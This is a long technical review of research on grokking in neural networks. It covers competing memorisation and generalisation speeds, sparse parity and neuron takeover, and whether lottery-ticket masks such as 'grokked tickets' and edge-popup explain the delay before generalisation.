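A network needs about 3,100 passes through the data to memorise them if they would fill half its capacity, and about 37 if they would fill a tenth. Generalisation time also falls as networks grow, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of weights. Memorisation time falls more steeply, so in large enough networks memorisation is faster than generalisation.

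Across the ten primes, the size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the smallest size at which all ten runs showed a delay. This smallest size was typically about 32 per cent below the crossing point. Knowing the crossing point gave better predictions than the prime alone or storage capacity alone. Song and Ye also extrapolated their formulas to larger primes and predicted that above about 168 (uncertainty range 149 to 193), no network size would show a delay in every run. They found no exceptions at 193, 197 or 199, but five in total at 173, 181 and 191.

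The title of an earlier version, Song and Ye's *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, is a stronger claim than a correlation can support. Song and Ye also count any positive delay as grokking. For each of the 24 combinations of prime and width that they ran on two kinds of hardware, the shortest delay was at most 16 passes. Their measurements therefore help to predict whether a delay appears, but do little to explain why some delays last for thousands of passes. Networks may also memorise part of the data while they learn division, so the generalisation time is not a pure measure of how fast the general solution develops.

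### Where the general solution comes from

The efficiency view and the selection hypothesis both describe two solutions that coexist until one displaces the other. Varma and colleagues tracked this in one run by splitting the network's scores into a part that waves could account for and a remainder, which they treated as memorisation. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200. By step 1,500 the wave part gave the correct answer a higher score than the remainder did, and test loss began to fall at about step 3,500. The split probably overstates the general circuit's share of the scores, because both circuits favour the same answers on training examples and some of the memorising circuit's score looks like waves.

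The memorising and generalising solutions overlap rather than occupying separate subnetworks. Varma told Filan that a memorising network and the generalising network it later becomes have much of their weight norm in the same weights, far more than chance would produce. The efficiency model treats the circuits as independent until their scores are added, which Varma called completely unrealistic but good enough for predictions. A selection hypothesis about groups of neurons or connections needs a more detailed account, because it has to identify which parts take over.

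Efficiency cannot explain how the general circuit gets started, since weight decay can't favour a circuit that the network doesn't yet have. Varma tentatively suggests that the circuit forms slowly because its components help only in combination, like the two attention heads in Nanda's example, whereas a network can memorise each answer separately. But something must initially cause gradient descent to strengthen those components. The most plausible theory Varma had heard was lottery tickets, in which very weak versions of the circuit are present from the start. To explain this first step, the efficiency view relies on the selection hypothesis instead of competing with it.

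The theory also depends on weight decay, although networks can grok without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits and that the two effects add up, which would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay. They do not explain why the time to generalise rises so steeply as the training set shrinks. Their theory describes which solution training should eventually favour, but it does not settle whether weight decay only favours the general solution or also speeds up the search for it.

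## Does a small set of neurons take over? Sparse parity

The efficiency account does not explain what strengthens a general solution while it is still too weak for weight decay to favour it. Sparse parity is a good task for studying this because the label is the product of k hidden entries out of n, so researchers know which inputs a useful neuron must respond to.

### How gradient descent finds the hidden entries

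Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on strings of 10 to 30 values, in which two to four hidden entries determined the label. They mostly drew fresh examples at every step. With a suitable learning rate, every kind of network solved every version of the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs.

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that training tries sets of entries at random until it finds the right one, even though accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then rose steeply, as it would in such a search. A random search sometimes succeeds almost at once, but in a million runs none finished much sooner than the median. Runs from the same initial weights also took similar times when they received different examples. And if each neuron searched independently, doubling the width should roughly halve the time. Instead, in tests with up to three million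 neurons, the time levelled off as width increased, and extra width mainly made very slow runs rarer.

They argue that the gradient contains a weak signal about the hidden entries from the first step. One example is a ReLU neuron whose incoming weights all equal 1, trained to give larger outputs for label y = +1 than for y = −1. On each example that activates the neuron, gradient descent changes weight i in proportion to y × xᵢ. If entry i is hidden, xᵢ occurs twice in this product and cancels, which leaves the product of the other k − 1 hidden entries. If entry i is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 entries. The neuron is active when most entries are +1, and this correlates more strongly with the shorter product.

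With five inputs and two hidden entries, the average over all 32 strings is 0.1875 for a hidden entry and −0.0625 for an irrelevant one. One step with learning rate η therefore raises the two hidden weights by 0.1875η and lowers the other three by 0.0625η. The signal weakens quickly as the task gets harder. With 41 inputs, it is about 0.063 per hidden entry when there are two, but only 0.0016 when there are four. The gradient on a small batch is too noisy to show a difference this small. Barak and colleagues calculate that the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n^(k−1) for n inputs and k hidden entries.

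They prove that training succeeds from this signal when k is even, every initial weight is +1 or −1, and each step uses a very large batch. In practice, networks also learned with other initial weights and with batches as small as one example. For odd k, the signal can vanish unless neurons have a bias term (a constant added to the weighted sum).

### Progress that accuracy does not show

Barak and colleagues also analysed an idealised network that shows why steady progress can produce a sudden rise in accuracy. They divided the inputs into k equal groups with one hidden entry in each, and made the network's output the product of k weighted sums, one for each group. On average over all inputs, the gradient changes only the weights on the hidden entries. With three groups and equal starting values, each of these weights follows

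dv/dt = v².

He and colleagues' equations for aligned waves have the same form. Starting from v = 1, the solution is v = 1/(1 − t). If the irrelevant weights in each group have a norm of 10, accuracy changes approximately as follows:

| Time | Weight on each hidden entry | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 93% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 100% |

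The useful weights grow fivefold before accuracy is noticeably better than chance. In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues likewise saw the loss improve only once the weights on the hidden entries exceeded all the others. They also found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose during the plateau, clearly faster than it would have if the weights had been moving at random.

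Such a measure can rule out a search with no memory, in which the time already spent has no bearing on the time remaining, but not every kind of search. Barak and colleagues point out that a program working through a fixed list of candidates also makes measurable progress, since its position in the list predicts when it will finish. Their case for gradual amplification depends more on the analysis of the gradient than on such a measure.

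Most of this evidence comes from training on fresh examples, without grokking. When Barak and colleagues gave a network of 100 neurons a fixed training set, it failed to generalise with too few examples, grokked with more, and generalised without a noticeable delay with many. More weight decay allowed it to generalise from fewer examples, but too much stopped it from learning at all. The signal in the first gradient may be hard to detect in a small training set. Merrill and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples, which is fewer than the 1,600 given by n^(k−1) for 40 inputs and three hidden entries, although that calculation leaves out constant factors.

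### From a thousand neurons to six or eight

Merrill and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons and looked for the neurons responsible for the solution. They used batches of 32, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.01, and tested each network on 100 strings outside the training set. They repeated the experiment five times with new training examples and initial weights.

To measure how many neurons a network was using, Merrill and colleagues ranked its hidden neurons by the norm of their incoming weights. The active subnetwork is the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that gives the same prediction as the whole network on every input in a chosen set. They call the number of neurons in this group the network's effective sparsity, so a lower number means a sparser network. They calculated it from training inputs alone.

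Effective sparsity fell by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped from chance to 100 per cent. The final active subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. The same pattern appeared with a tenth of the weight decay and with four hidden entries instead of three.

The measure may make the change look more sudden than it was. A group of neurons has to match the whole network on every input, so one borderline example can keep many neurons in the active subnetwork until late in training. The ranking also ignores outgoing weights, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 moves it up the ranking without changing the network's output. Neither problem affects the main result that six or eight neurons were enough to reproduce the trained network's predictions.

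Merrill and colleagues followed the norms of these surviving neurons back through training and compared them with the norms of all the other neurons and of a random group of the same size. The three groups had similar average norms until shortly before the transition. The norms of the surviving neurons then grew rapidly, while the others slowly decayed. Plots of individual neurons showed that those with the largest norms at memorisation grew a little more and then died out. The neurons that later took over had been largely inactive at that stage.

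Merrill and colleagues conclude that a dense subnetwork and a sparse, largely separate one compete to determine the output. Growing weights can make a network sparser because a few neurons with very large weights can outweigh the rest, even before the rest reach zero.

The two subnetworks may be more separate on some tasks than on others. Varma found that they overlap considerably on modular addition. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that in language models, the set of neurons with the strongest causal effect on grammatical agreement generally shrank during training, and each later set was largely a subset of the one before. This is closer to gradual pruning than to a takeover by previously inactive neurons.

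### What six neurons can compute

Merrill and colleagues used the number of surviving neurons to suggest how the networks might compute parity. A simple method for three hidden entries uses eight neurons, one for each possible combination of signs. They also constructed a network that needs only six. The table shows each neuron's output for two inputs that differ only in the third hidden entry.

| Weighted sum before ReLU | Outgoing weight | Output for (−1, −1, +1) | Output for (−1, −1, −1) |
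|---|---|---|---|
| −x₁ − x₂ + 10x₃ − 9 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| −x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ − x₂ − 10x₃ − 9 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Network output** | | **7** | **−1** |

For the first input, the network adds 10 × 1 and −1 × 3 to get 7, and the positive sign gives the correct label, +1. For the second, it gets −1, which also has the correct sign. Each of the four neurons with an outgoing weight of 10 responds to exactly one of the four combinations labelled +1. The other two neurons respond to all four combinations labelled −1. They also respond to two of the combinations labelled +1, but there the neuron with weight 10 contributes more, so the sum stays positive.

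An even smaller solution exists. Let X be the sum of the three hidden entries. Four neurons, one of which always outputs 1, can compute

1 + 2 × ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1),

which equals −1, 1, −1 and 1 when X is −3, −1, 1 and 3. None of the five runs ended with four neurons. Training therefore found a sparse solution but not the sparsest one, which is unsurprising because weight decay penalises the size of the weights, not the number of neurons.

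Merrill and colleagues present the link between the surviving neurons and these constructions as speculation. Two networks with the same number of neurons can compute parity in different ways, so confirming the link would require comparing the weights or checking which combinations of the hidden entries activate each neuron.

### Whether the surviving neurons had a head start

The takeover supports the selection hypothesis only if the surviving neurons already computed something useful, and we can't tell from their norms whether they did. Suppose a neuron has 40 incoming weights of size 0.1. If the three weights on the hidden entries double, the neuron becomes much more sensitive to those entries relative to the rest, but its norm rises by only 11 per cent. A useful feature could therefore form before the norm changes much. It is also possible that the surviving neurons were no better than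 the others until shortly before the transition.

Merrill and colleagues also measured how often the surviving neurons alone gave the same test predictions as the whole network. Agreement became complete at the transition. Before then, however, the whole network's test accuracy was at chance. Even if the surviving neurons had already computed parity perfectly, they would have agreed with the whole network only about half the time, so low agreement at that stage does not show that they were useless. Comparing their predictions with the correct labels would be more informative.

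A different version of the task provides better evidence of a head start. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) describes a network of 100 neurons trained on fresh strings of 50 values with five hidden entries. Each neuron started with only two non-zero incoming weights. After training, the experimenters kept the five neurons with the largest norms, reset them to their initial weights and trained them alone. The test error of these five neurons was high at first but fell quickly, whereas most groups of five neurons with new random weights did not learn nearly as well.

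The five neurons therefore had favourable starting weights but did not yet solve the task. Starting with so few connections probably made luck matter more than usual. If the connections were placed at random, about 18 of the 100 neurons would start connected to exactly one hidden entry, and most of the others to none. In Merrill and colleagues' networks, every neuron was connected to every input, so the differences between neurons were smaller. Bautiste and colleagues' kernel study of sparse parity did use a training set small enough for grokking, but it measured features of the whole network, not of individual neurons.

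### Whether sparsity causes generalisation

Merrill and colleagues write that the takeover by the sparse subnetwork is "likely a causal effect of norm growth". Their experiments show only that the two happen at about the same time. They attribute the fall in the number of active neurons to weight decay. Weight decay could also improve test accuracy independently of sparsity, in which case sparsity would accompany generalisation without causing it.

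Later studies have found similar timing on other tasks. In *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), which uses data from a simple model of magnetism, many neurons became inactive between about 10,000 and 17,000 passes through the training set, while the network was grokking. Grokking did not occur in a comparison where the number of inactive neurons stayed constant. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that the share of inactive neurons falls during memorisation and then rises, and proposes using this pattern to predict grokking. Stronger weight decay made the turning point earlier and shortened the delay. The share of inactive neurons is therefore a plausible predictor, but weight decay may cause both changes.

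One way to separate them is to make a network sparser directly. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, a preprint from August 2026, added seven mechanisms to a network of 1,000 hidden neurons:

- Input gating scales each input entry up or down, depending on the rest of the input.
- Gain modulation changes how strongly each neuron responds, also depending on the input.
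- Threshold modulation changes how large a neuron's weighted sum must be before the neuron becomes active on a given input.
- Homeostasis slowly raises this threshold for neurons that are active on more than 12 per cent of examples and lowers it for those that are active less often.
- Structural plasticity keeps the 35 per cent of incoming connections with the largest weights and masks the rest, updating the mask every 10 passes through the training set.
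- Lateral inhibition reduces each neuron's activity in proportion to the average activity of the others.
- Activation decorrelation adds a penalty when different neurons respond to the examples in similar ways.

Leon used the same task and training settings as Merrill and colleagues and ran each combination of mechanisms 20 times. With none of the mechanisms, the network reached perfect training accuracy after an average of 70 passes and perfect test accuracy after 137. With all seven, it reached perfect training accuracy after 16 passes and perfect test accuracy after 18. With structural plasticity alone, it reached perfect test accuracy after 43 passes, and with homeostasis alone, after 69. Using these two together came close to the result with all seven.

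Comparing combinations with and without structural plasticity shows more clearly what it contributes:

| Mechanisms | Structural plasticity | Passes to fit training set | Passes to generalise | Delay | Final active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but inhibition and decorrelation | Yes | 16 | 17 | 1 | 7 |
| Homeostasis and structural plasticity | Yes | 19 | 22 | 3 | 7 |
| All but gain modulation and homeostasis | Yes | 28 | 36 | 8 | 24 |
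| All but homeostasis | Yes | 26 | 35 | 9 | 8 |
| All but input gating and structural plasticity | No | 20 | 62 | 42 | 11 |
| Gain modulation and homeostasis | No | 20 | 66 | 46 | 7 |

The combinations without structural plasticity fitted the training set about as quickly as the others but took much longer to generalise, so the mask does more than speed up training as a whole. The ratio of generalisation time to fitting time also falls, from about 2 in the plain network to about 1.2 with homeostasis and structural plasticity. But even the plain network's delay was modest. Its 67 passes through 1,000 examples, in batches of 32, are about 2,100 training steps.

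The last column complicates Leon's conclusion that networks generalise sooner when they form a small active subnetwork. The combination of gain modulation and homeostasis also ended with about seven active neurons, but its delay was 46 passes. Another combination ended with 24 active neurons and had a delay of only eight passes. The size of the final set therefore doesn't determine how long the network takes to generalise. Learning sparse parity may usually produce a small set of active neurons, whether the network generalises quickly or slowly.

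Leon's mask is a direct intervention, so it is stronger evidence than the timing of changes in an ordinary run. But a fixed rule outside gradient descent chooses the connections, so the result does not show that ordinary training makes a similar choice during the delay. The mask also removes connections, whereas the active subnetwork is defined in terms of neurons. With 35 per cent of connections left, a neuron has 14 inputs on average instead of 40, so the benefit might come from having fewer irrelevant inputs to use for memorising. Leon's comparisons do not include a random mask of the same density, which would show how much of the benefit depends on keeping the largest weights. Experiments that choose connections from a network that has already generalised include such controls.

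The same mask had mixed effects on a second task. The inputs had 40,000 dimensions and came from four clusters, and clusters on opposite sides of the centre shared a label. Five per cent of the training labels were wrong. Without homeostasis, none of 12 combinations generalised within 5,000 steps when all connections were active, but all 12 reached 90 per cent test accuracy with the mask. With homeostasis, the network reached 90 per cent sooner with the mask in all 17 comparisons, but took longer to reach perfect test accuracy in 16.

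## Does choosing the right connections remove the delay?

Leon's mask kept the connections that were largest at the time, and on sparse parity it nearly removed the delay. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo instead took their masks from networks that had already generalised. Their paper, *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023, later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*), argues that the delay is the time a network takes to find a good set of connections, and that a smaller weight norm or greater sparsity alone cannot explain grokking.

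### Making a grokked ticket

Most of the experiments use addition modulo 67, with 40 per cent of the pairs used for training. The 2023 version used all 4,489 pairs. The journal version used 2,211, which is the number of pairs with a greater than b, so no test sum was a training sum with its numbers swapped. This matters because the network adds the embeddings of a and b, so it gives the same output for 5 + 4 and 4 + 5. Each embedding has 500 entries, which feed into 48 ReLU neurons. Two more sets of weights turn the neurons' outputs into a score for each answer.

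Minegishi and colleagues trained this network until it generalised. They then followed Frankle and Carbin's procedure, pruning 60 per cent of the connections and retraining the rest from their initial weights. They use the term "grokked ticket" for a lottery ticket made from a network that has already generalised.

In the 2023 version, the full network took 21,497 epochs (passes through the training set) to reach 90 per cent test accuracy, and the grokked ticket took 566. The ticket's training and test accuracy rose almost together, at about the time the full network was fitting its training set. The mask therefore removed nearly all of the delay between memorisation and generalisation, rather than speeding up both equally.

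Grokked tickets also generalised sooner in a one-layer transformer, in a four-layer network for recognising handwritten digits, and on subtraction, multiplication and a² + b² modulo 67. The exact share of connections removed wasn't critical, though generalisation was fastest with 50 per cent removed in the 2023 version and 70 per cent in the journal version. With 90 per cent removed, the network didn't generalise, perhaps because too few connections remained.

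Only masks taken late in training worked. In the 2023 version, masks from epochs 2,000, 10,000 and 16,000 failed, while one from epoch 28,000 worked. In the journal version, no mask from before epoch 25,000 led to full generalisation. The full network eventually generalises, so pruning it too early removes connections that it would have used later. The largest weights at memorisation are poor predictors of the later solution, much as the largest neurons were in Merrill and colleagues' networks.

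Minegishi and colleagues also compared the masks from different epochs with the final one. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of connections that both masks keep divided by the number that at least one keeps. Two unrelated masks that each keep 40 per cent of connections would score about 0.25, and identical masks score 1. The similarity rose in every layer as test accuracy rose. A network's mask has to match its final mask by the end of training, so only the timing of the rise is informative. The same timing would appear if the network were building new features during the transition, since that also changes which weights are largest.

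The mask's benefit came from the pattern of connections among the neurons that kept incoming weights, not from the removal of useless neurons. In the trained network, some neurons had lost all their incoming weights. They accounted for 18.75 per cent of the connections, the share that nine of the 48 neurons would have. Removing only those neurons did not speed up generalisation, and restoring them while keeping the rest of the mask made almost no difference to the ticket's speed. The work on sparse parity, by contrast, concerned which neurons survive.

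### Matching the norm

Removing connections also makes the initial weight norm smaller, which could itself shorten the delay. To test this, Minegishi and colleagues kept all the connections and multiplied every initial weight by the same factor, chosen to give the full network the same norm as the ticket. They did this once for the usual L2 norm and once for the L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values. The 2023 version gives these times to 90 per cent test accuracy:

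| Network | Epochs |
|---|---|
| Full network | 21,497 |
| Full network with the ticket's L1 norm | 15,364 |
| Full network with the ticket's L2 norm | 9,659 |
| Sparse network with a mask chosen before training | 35,297 |
| Edge-popup, starting from a memorising network | 6,611 |
| Grokked ticket | 566 |

Matching the L2 norm made the full network generalise 2.2 times as fast, but the ticket was 17 times as fast as that matched network. Norm therefore matters, but it explains only a small part of the difference. A smaller norm did not always help. If the surviving connections had typical starting weights, matching the norm would multiply the full network's weights by about 0.63 for L2 and 0.40 for L1, yet the L1-matched network generalised later.

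The L2 control also helps to rule out a smaller initial output as the explanation. This matters because Kumar and colleagues found that output scale affects the delay. With random weights, keeping 40 per cent of a neuron's inputs shrinks its weighted sum to about 0.63 times its original size, and multiplying all its weights by 0.63 has the same effect. The ticket and the rescaled network should therefore start with outputs of similar size, although their outputs could differ if the mask fits the initial weights unusually well.

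The control matches the norm only at the start of training. During training, the L2 norms of all the networks fell as test accuracy rose and ended at similar values, while their L1 norms ended at different values. A 2026 preprint, *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, matches the norm throughout. Its experiments added a training objective that specifies the structure a small transformer needs for the task. This allowed the network to generalise even though its norm became two to three times as large. None of 15 ordinary training runs generalised when forced through the same sequence of norms. Two networks with the same norm at every step can therefore behave very differently, but these norms were unusually large, so the norm may still matter in an ordinary run.

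Minegishi and colleagues agree with the weight-norm view that general solutions are simpler and that weight decay helps networks find them, but they argue that the norm is too crude a measure of simplicity. This is compatible with the theory of Varma and colleagues, who compare the efficiency of different circuits and don't claim that all networks with the same norm generalise equally fast.

### Matching the sparsity

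The ticket might also be faster simply because it has fewer connections. Minegishi and colleagues compared it with equally sparse networks whose masks came from four methods that work before training:

- Random pruning removes connections by chance.
- SNIP keeps the connections whose removal would change the training loss most, according to the first gradient.
- GraSP tries to keep connections that preserve the strength of the gradient after pruning.
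- SynFlow uses no data and keeps connections that lie on strong paths from input to output.

The networks from SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow all generalised more slowly than the full network, and some were even slower than the randomly pruned one. In the table above, the network with a mask chosen before training took 35,297 epochs, over 60 times as long as the equally sparse grokked ticket.

But these methods are weak baselines. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025), a preprint, notes that SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow fail a basic test in which researchers randomly shuffle each mask within every layer. If a method chooses individual connections well, shuffling them should make the network perform worse. The comparison therefore shows only that the grokked mask is better than several masks that may offer little more than a suitable number of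 connections in each layer. Shuffling the grokked mask within each layer would be a closer control, because it would change the arrangement of the connections but not their number in each layer.

Other kinds of sparsity do shorten the delay. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026), a preprint on small transformers, tested a design that sends each input through only some of several small networks. On modular addition, this design reached 99 per cent test accuracy after about 8,700 epochs, compared with about 24,000 for the ordinary design. In 20 runs of each design, lasting up to 40,000 epochs, all the sparse networks grokked but only 12 of the ordinary ones did. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, gave a similar speed-up without choosing any particular connections. Sparsity may therefore help even when it doesn't preserve a ticket, although a poorly chosen fixed mask can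 delay generalisation.

### Learning a mask while the weights stay fixed

The other main experiment does not take its mask from a network that has already generalised. It uses edge-popup, Ramanujan and colleagues' method of scoring connections and keeping the best ones while the weights stay fixed. After each step, the scores change according to

new score = old score − α × (∂L/∂I) × Z × w.

Here L is the training loss, I is the total input to the receiving neuron, Z is the output of the sending neuron, w is the fixed weight and α is a step size. Suppose ∂L/∂I = −0.5, so a larger input to the receiving neuron would reduce the loss. If Z = 2 and α = 0.1, the score of a connection with weight 0.3 rises by 0.03, and the score of one with weight −0.3 falls by 0.03. Connections outside the current mask also get new scores, so they can return to it.

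In the 2023 version, Minegishi and colleagues trained a network normally for 400 epochs, by which time it had memorised the training set, and then switched to edge-popup with 60 per cent of connections removed. They tried networks of the standard width and 4, 8 and 16 times as wide. All of them generalised sooner than with ordinary training. When edge-popup began from random weights, the narrower networks failed to generalise.

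The journal version reports a weaker result. Starting from a memorising network, edge-popup reached a test accuracy of 0.92 after 2,000 epochs, while ordinary training with weight decay reached 1.00. Selecting a subset of the memorising network's weights, without changing their values, was therefore enough to solve most new sums, but changing the weights gave higher accuracy in this comparison.

Edge-popup's failure on random weights suggests that memorisation helps form useful features. The proofs on strong lottery tickets imply that a random network contains good subnetworks if it is wide enough, so success in the widest networks would be unsurprising. At the standard width, however, edge-popup succeeded only after ordinary training had changed the weights. This fits the weaker version of the selection hypothesis, in which useful features may not exist at initialisation but do by the end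 of memorisation.

Edge-popup can create features as well as select existing ones, because pruning changes what the neurons compute and there are an enormous number of combinations of connections to choose from. A neuron in a memorising network may have no clear wave in its weights until the right 60 per cent of them are removed. The experiment therefore shows that choosing connections can produce a general solution, but not that the memorising network was already using the features in that solution.

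The times in the table suggest that finding a mask is slow even when nothing else has to change. Edge-popup needed 6,611 epochs, more than ten times as many as a ticket with a ready-made mask. This is some evidence that searching for a mask could account for a long delay. But edge-popup searches by changing scores, while ordinary gradient descent changes weights, so the time one takes is a poor guide to how long the other would take.

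### Why a mask can pass on the solution

*Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* claims in its workshop abstract that finding lottery tickets is "key to transitioning from memorization to generalization". The grokked ticket experiment cannot establish this, because its mask gives the network information from the end of training.

A mask can even pass on the frequency of a wave. Suppose that a neuron's weights for the numbers 0 to 11 form one wave:

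1, 0.87, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.87, −1, −0.87, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.87.

Removing the smaller half gives the mask

1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1.

When Minegishi and colleagues plotted their masks for modular addition, the grokked masks had periodic patterns that matched the trained weights, and the masks from SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and random pruning did not. The gaps in a grokked mask fall where the wave in the weights crosses zero, so their spacing gives the wave's frequency. Minegishi and colleagues take the match as a sign that the grokked ticket has a good structure. The match is also direct evidence that part of the trigonometric solution was in the mask before retraining began.

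At epoch 2,000, the weights of neurons in the retrained grokked ticket already formed waves like those in a fully trained network, while neurons in the full network had no clear frequency. Minegishi and colleagues measured this with an entropy that is high when a neuron's weights mix many frequencies and low when one dominates. This entropy fell much sooner in the ticket than in the full network, where it fell as test accuracy rose.

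The mask could store far more than a few frequencies. The network has 115,000 weights, and specifying which 40 per cent to keep takes about 112,000 bits, whereas listing the answers to all 2,211 sums would take only about 13,400 bits. The first run never trained on the test labels, so the mask cannot contain them, but it can contain much of what the network inferred from its training examples over tens of thousands of epochs.

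In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou and colleagues had already pointed out that when a mask from a trained network lets an untrained one recognise digits, the information from training can only have come through the mask. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022) treats the mask as a restriction on where training can go. Fixing the removed weights at zero leaves a much smaller set of possible networks, and with a good mask that set still contains a low-error solution. Random masks, or masks based on weight size at the reset point, lead to higher error after training. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* accordingly groups grokked masks with other methods that put all or part of the known solution into the network.

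All three views of grokking would predict that the ticket generalises quickly. If the original run selected waves that were present from the start, the mask would show which ones. If it built the waves during the delay, the mask would have the same gaps as the final weights. If weight decay gradually removed an inefficient memorising circuit, the mask would remove many of the same connections at once. The experiment shows that a suitable subset of connections, trained from the original weights, is enough to generalise quickly, but it does not show why the original network took so long.

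Edge-popup comes closest to answering this objection, since its mask is derived from the training set and a memorising network. But it replaces ordinary training after memorisation, so it does not show what an ordinary network does during the delay either.

Minegishi and colleagues also argue that weight decay works as a "structure explorer", necessary for finding the subnetwork but not afterwards. They raised the pruning rate from 80 per cent in steps of one percentage point, and with 81 per cent of connections removed, the ticket generalised fully without weight decay. However, the mask came from a run with weight decay, so the ticket still benefited from it indirectly. Gromov's networks grokked without any regularisation, so weight decay isn't always needed to find a general solution.

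### What "structure" means

Even if norm and sparsity cannot explain the ticket's speed, the cause need not be a single property called "structure". The grokked mask could differ from the other masks in which numbers each neuron responds to, how many connections each layer has, which frequencies it favours, or how well it matches the initial weights. Any of these differences could matter, and the controls do not separate them.

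The journal version treats the network as a graph, with neurons as points and connections as lines, to describe its structure more precisely. As test accuracy rose, the average number of steps between two points increased and then levelled off, and groups of closely connected neighbours became less common. The Ramanujan gap, which compares a graph's connectivity with that of an ideal sparse graph, fell steadily from the start of training, so it does not mark the transition to generalisation. Minegishi and colleagues did not alter any of these properties separately to see whether the delay changed.

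Frankle and Carbin's control, which keeps the mask but draws new random weights, would show how much the mask's effect depends on its match with the initial weights. The preprint *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports such a comparison for image recognition. A ticket with 10 per cent of the original weights reached 83.7 per cent test accuracy, compared with 84.9 per cent for the full network. The same mask with new random weights reached 80.9 per cent, so the initial weights helped, but the mask was useful without them. This was ordinary training rather than grokking, and a small loss of final accuracy could correspond to a large or small change in a grokking delay.

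Sparse masks may not be necessary. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026), a preprint on transformers, reports that biasing the network towards the right attention structure, without any pruning, worked as well as or better than transferring a lottery ticket. Full generalisation required both this structure and control of the weight norm. If this holds more widely, generalisation depends on both norm and structure, so showing that one is not a complete explanation does not show that the other is.

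### Finding tickets by their features

Bebchuk and Shavit define structure more exactly, using networks that detect groups of four active inputs. An embedding first mixes the inputs, so individual weights in the next layer look random. They multiply the embedding weights by the next layer's weights to find how strongly each neuron responds to each original input. They can then inspect every combination of a neuron and a group, which they call a location.

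The useful pattern is four positive weights for a neuron that raises the output, and one positive weight and three negative ones for a neuron that lowers it. A location's distance from a useful pattern is the number of its weights that have the wrong sign or are too close to zero. For example, the weights 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 are at distance one from the all-positive pattern.

Under this definition, a lottery ticket is a set of locations that are near useful patterns at initialisation. Different masks can realise the same ticket. Each mask must leave those locations near their patterns after the weights are reset to their initial values, and retraining must then give almost the accuracy of the full network.

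To test whether tickets are more than sparse networks, Bebchuk and Shavit compared layers with the same number of weights. For the ticket, they trained a larger network, estimated how much each weight mattered to the loss, and kept half the connections. The last column gives the share of each network's final patterns that began with at most one wrong sign.

| Layer | Weights in use | Test accuracy | Patterns that began close |
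|---|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, all connections | 256 | 0.707 | 61% |
| 32 neurons, random half of connections | 256 | 0.736 | 55% |
| 32 neurons, ticket | 256 | 0.767 | 69% |
| 32 neurons, all connections | 512 | 0.771 | 59% |

Spreading 256 weights over more neurons with a random mask gave almost half of the improvement from 0.707 to 0.771, and the ticket gave nearly all of it. The random mask and the ticket each left about 37 per cent of all locations close to a useful pattern, but the ticket's near matches were more often in the places where the final patterns formed. This is a measurable difference between two equally sparse networks, which the comparison with SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow in modular addition did not provide.

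Bebchuk and Shavit then tried to find tickets before training finished. At epochs 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, they made masks by ranking locations by their distance from a useful pattern, by how fast they were moving towards one, or by both. They compared these feature-based masks with SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow, masks based on current weight size, and a version of Early-Bird, which also uses weight size. After retraining, the feature-based masks gave higher accuracy and more exact patterns in most comparisons. Their accuracy advantage over masks based on weight size was small and disappeared later in training, but their advantage in exact patterns was much larger. In networks with 128 or more neurons, nearly every method worked well.

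These rules also use information that an ordinary network lacks, namely which inputs form each group and which patterns to look for. Like the grokked mask, they therefore contain part of the answer, but in a different form. A mask from the fully trained network still did best when the weights were reset to their original values. When Bebchuk and Shavit drew new random weights, that mask lost part of its advantage, and the feature-based rules became more competitive because they ranked the new weights directly. How well a mask works therefore depends partly on the weights it is applied to.

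Bebchuk and Shavit found that useful structure could be identified by weight size only after training had strengthened it. Their experiments did not involve delayed generalisation, and the useful patterns were simple enough to occur often by chance. But the finding suggests another reason why masks from before epoch 25,000 might fail in modular addition. A grokking network could contain weak waves that pruning by weight size would miss. Detecting them would require examining what the network computes before its test accuracy rises.

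## Is the solution present before test accuracy rises?

Nanda and colleagues looked for early signs of the general solution in their transformer for addition modulo 113. The finished network relied on five frequencies, so they measured how much these frequencies had contributed at each stage of training. Their contribution had been growing for about 8,000 passes through the training set while test accuracy stayed low. Later researchers have looked for the solution even earlier, when a network has only just memorised its training set.

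### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues compute both of their main measures from the scores the network gives every possible answer for each of the 12,769 sums. A Fourier transform rewrites these scores as a combination of waves in a and b.

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting everything except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. It falls when these waves can give the right answers by themselves.
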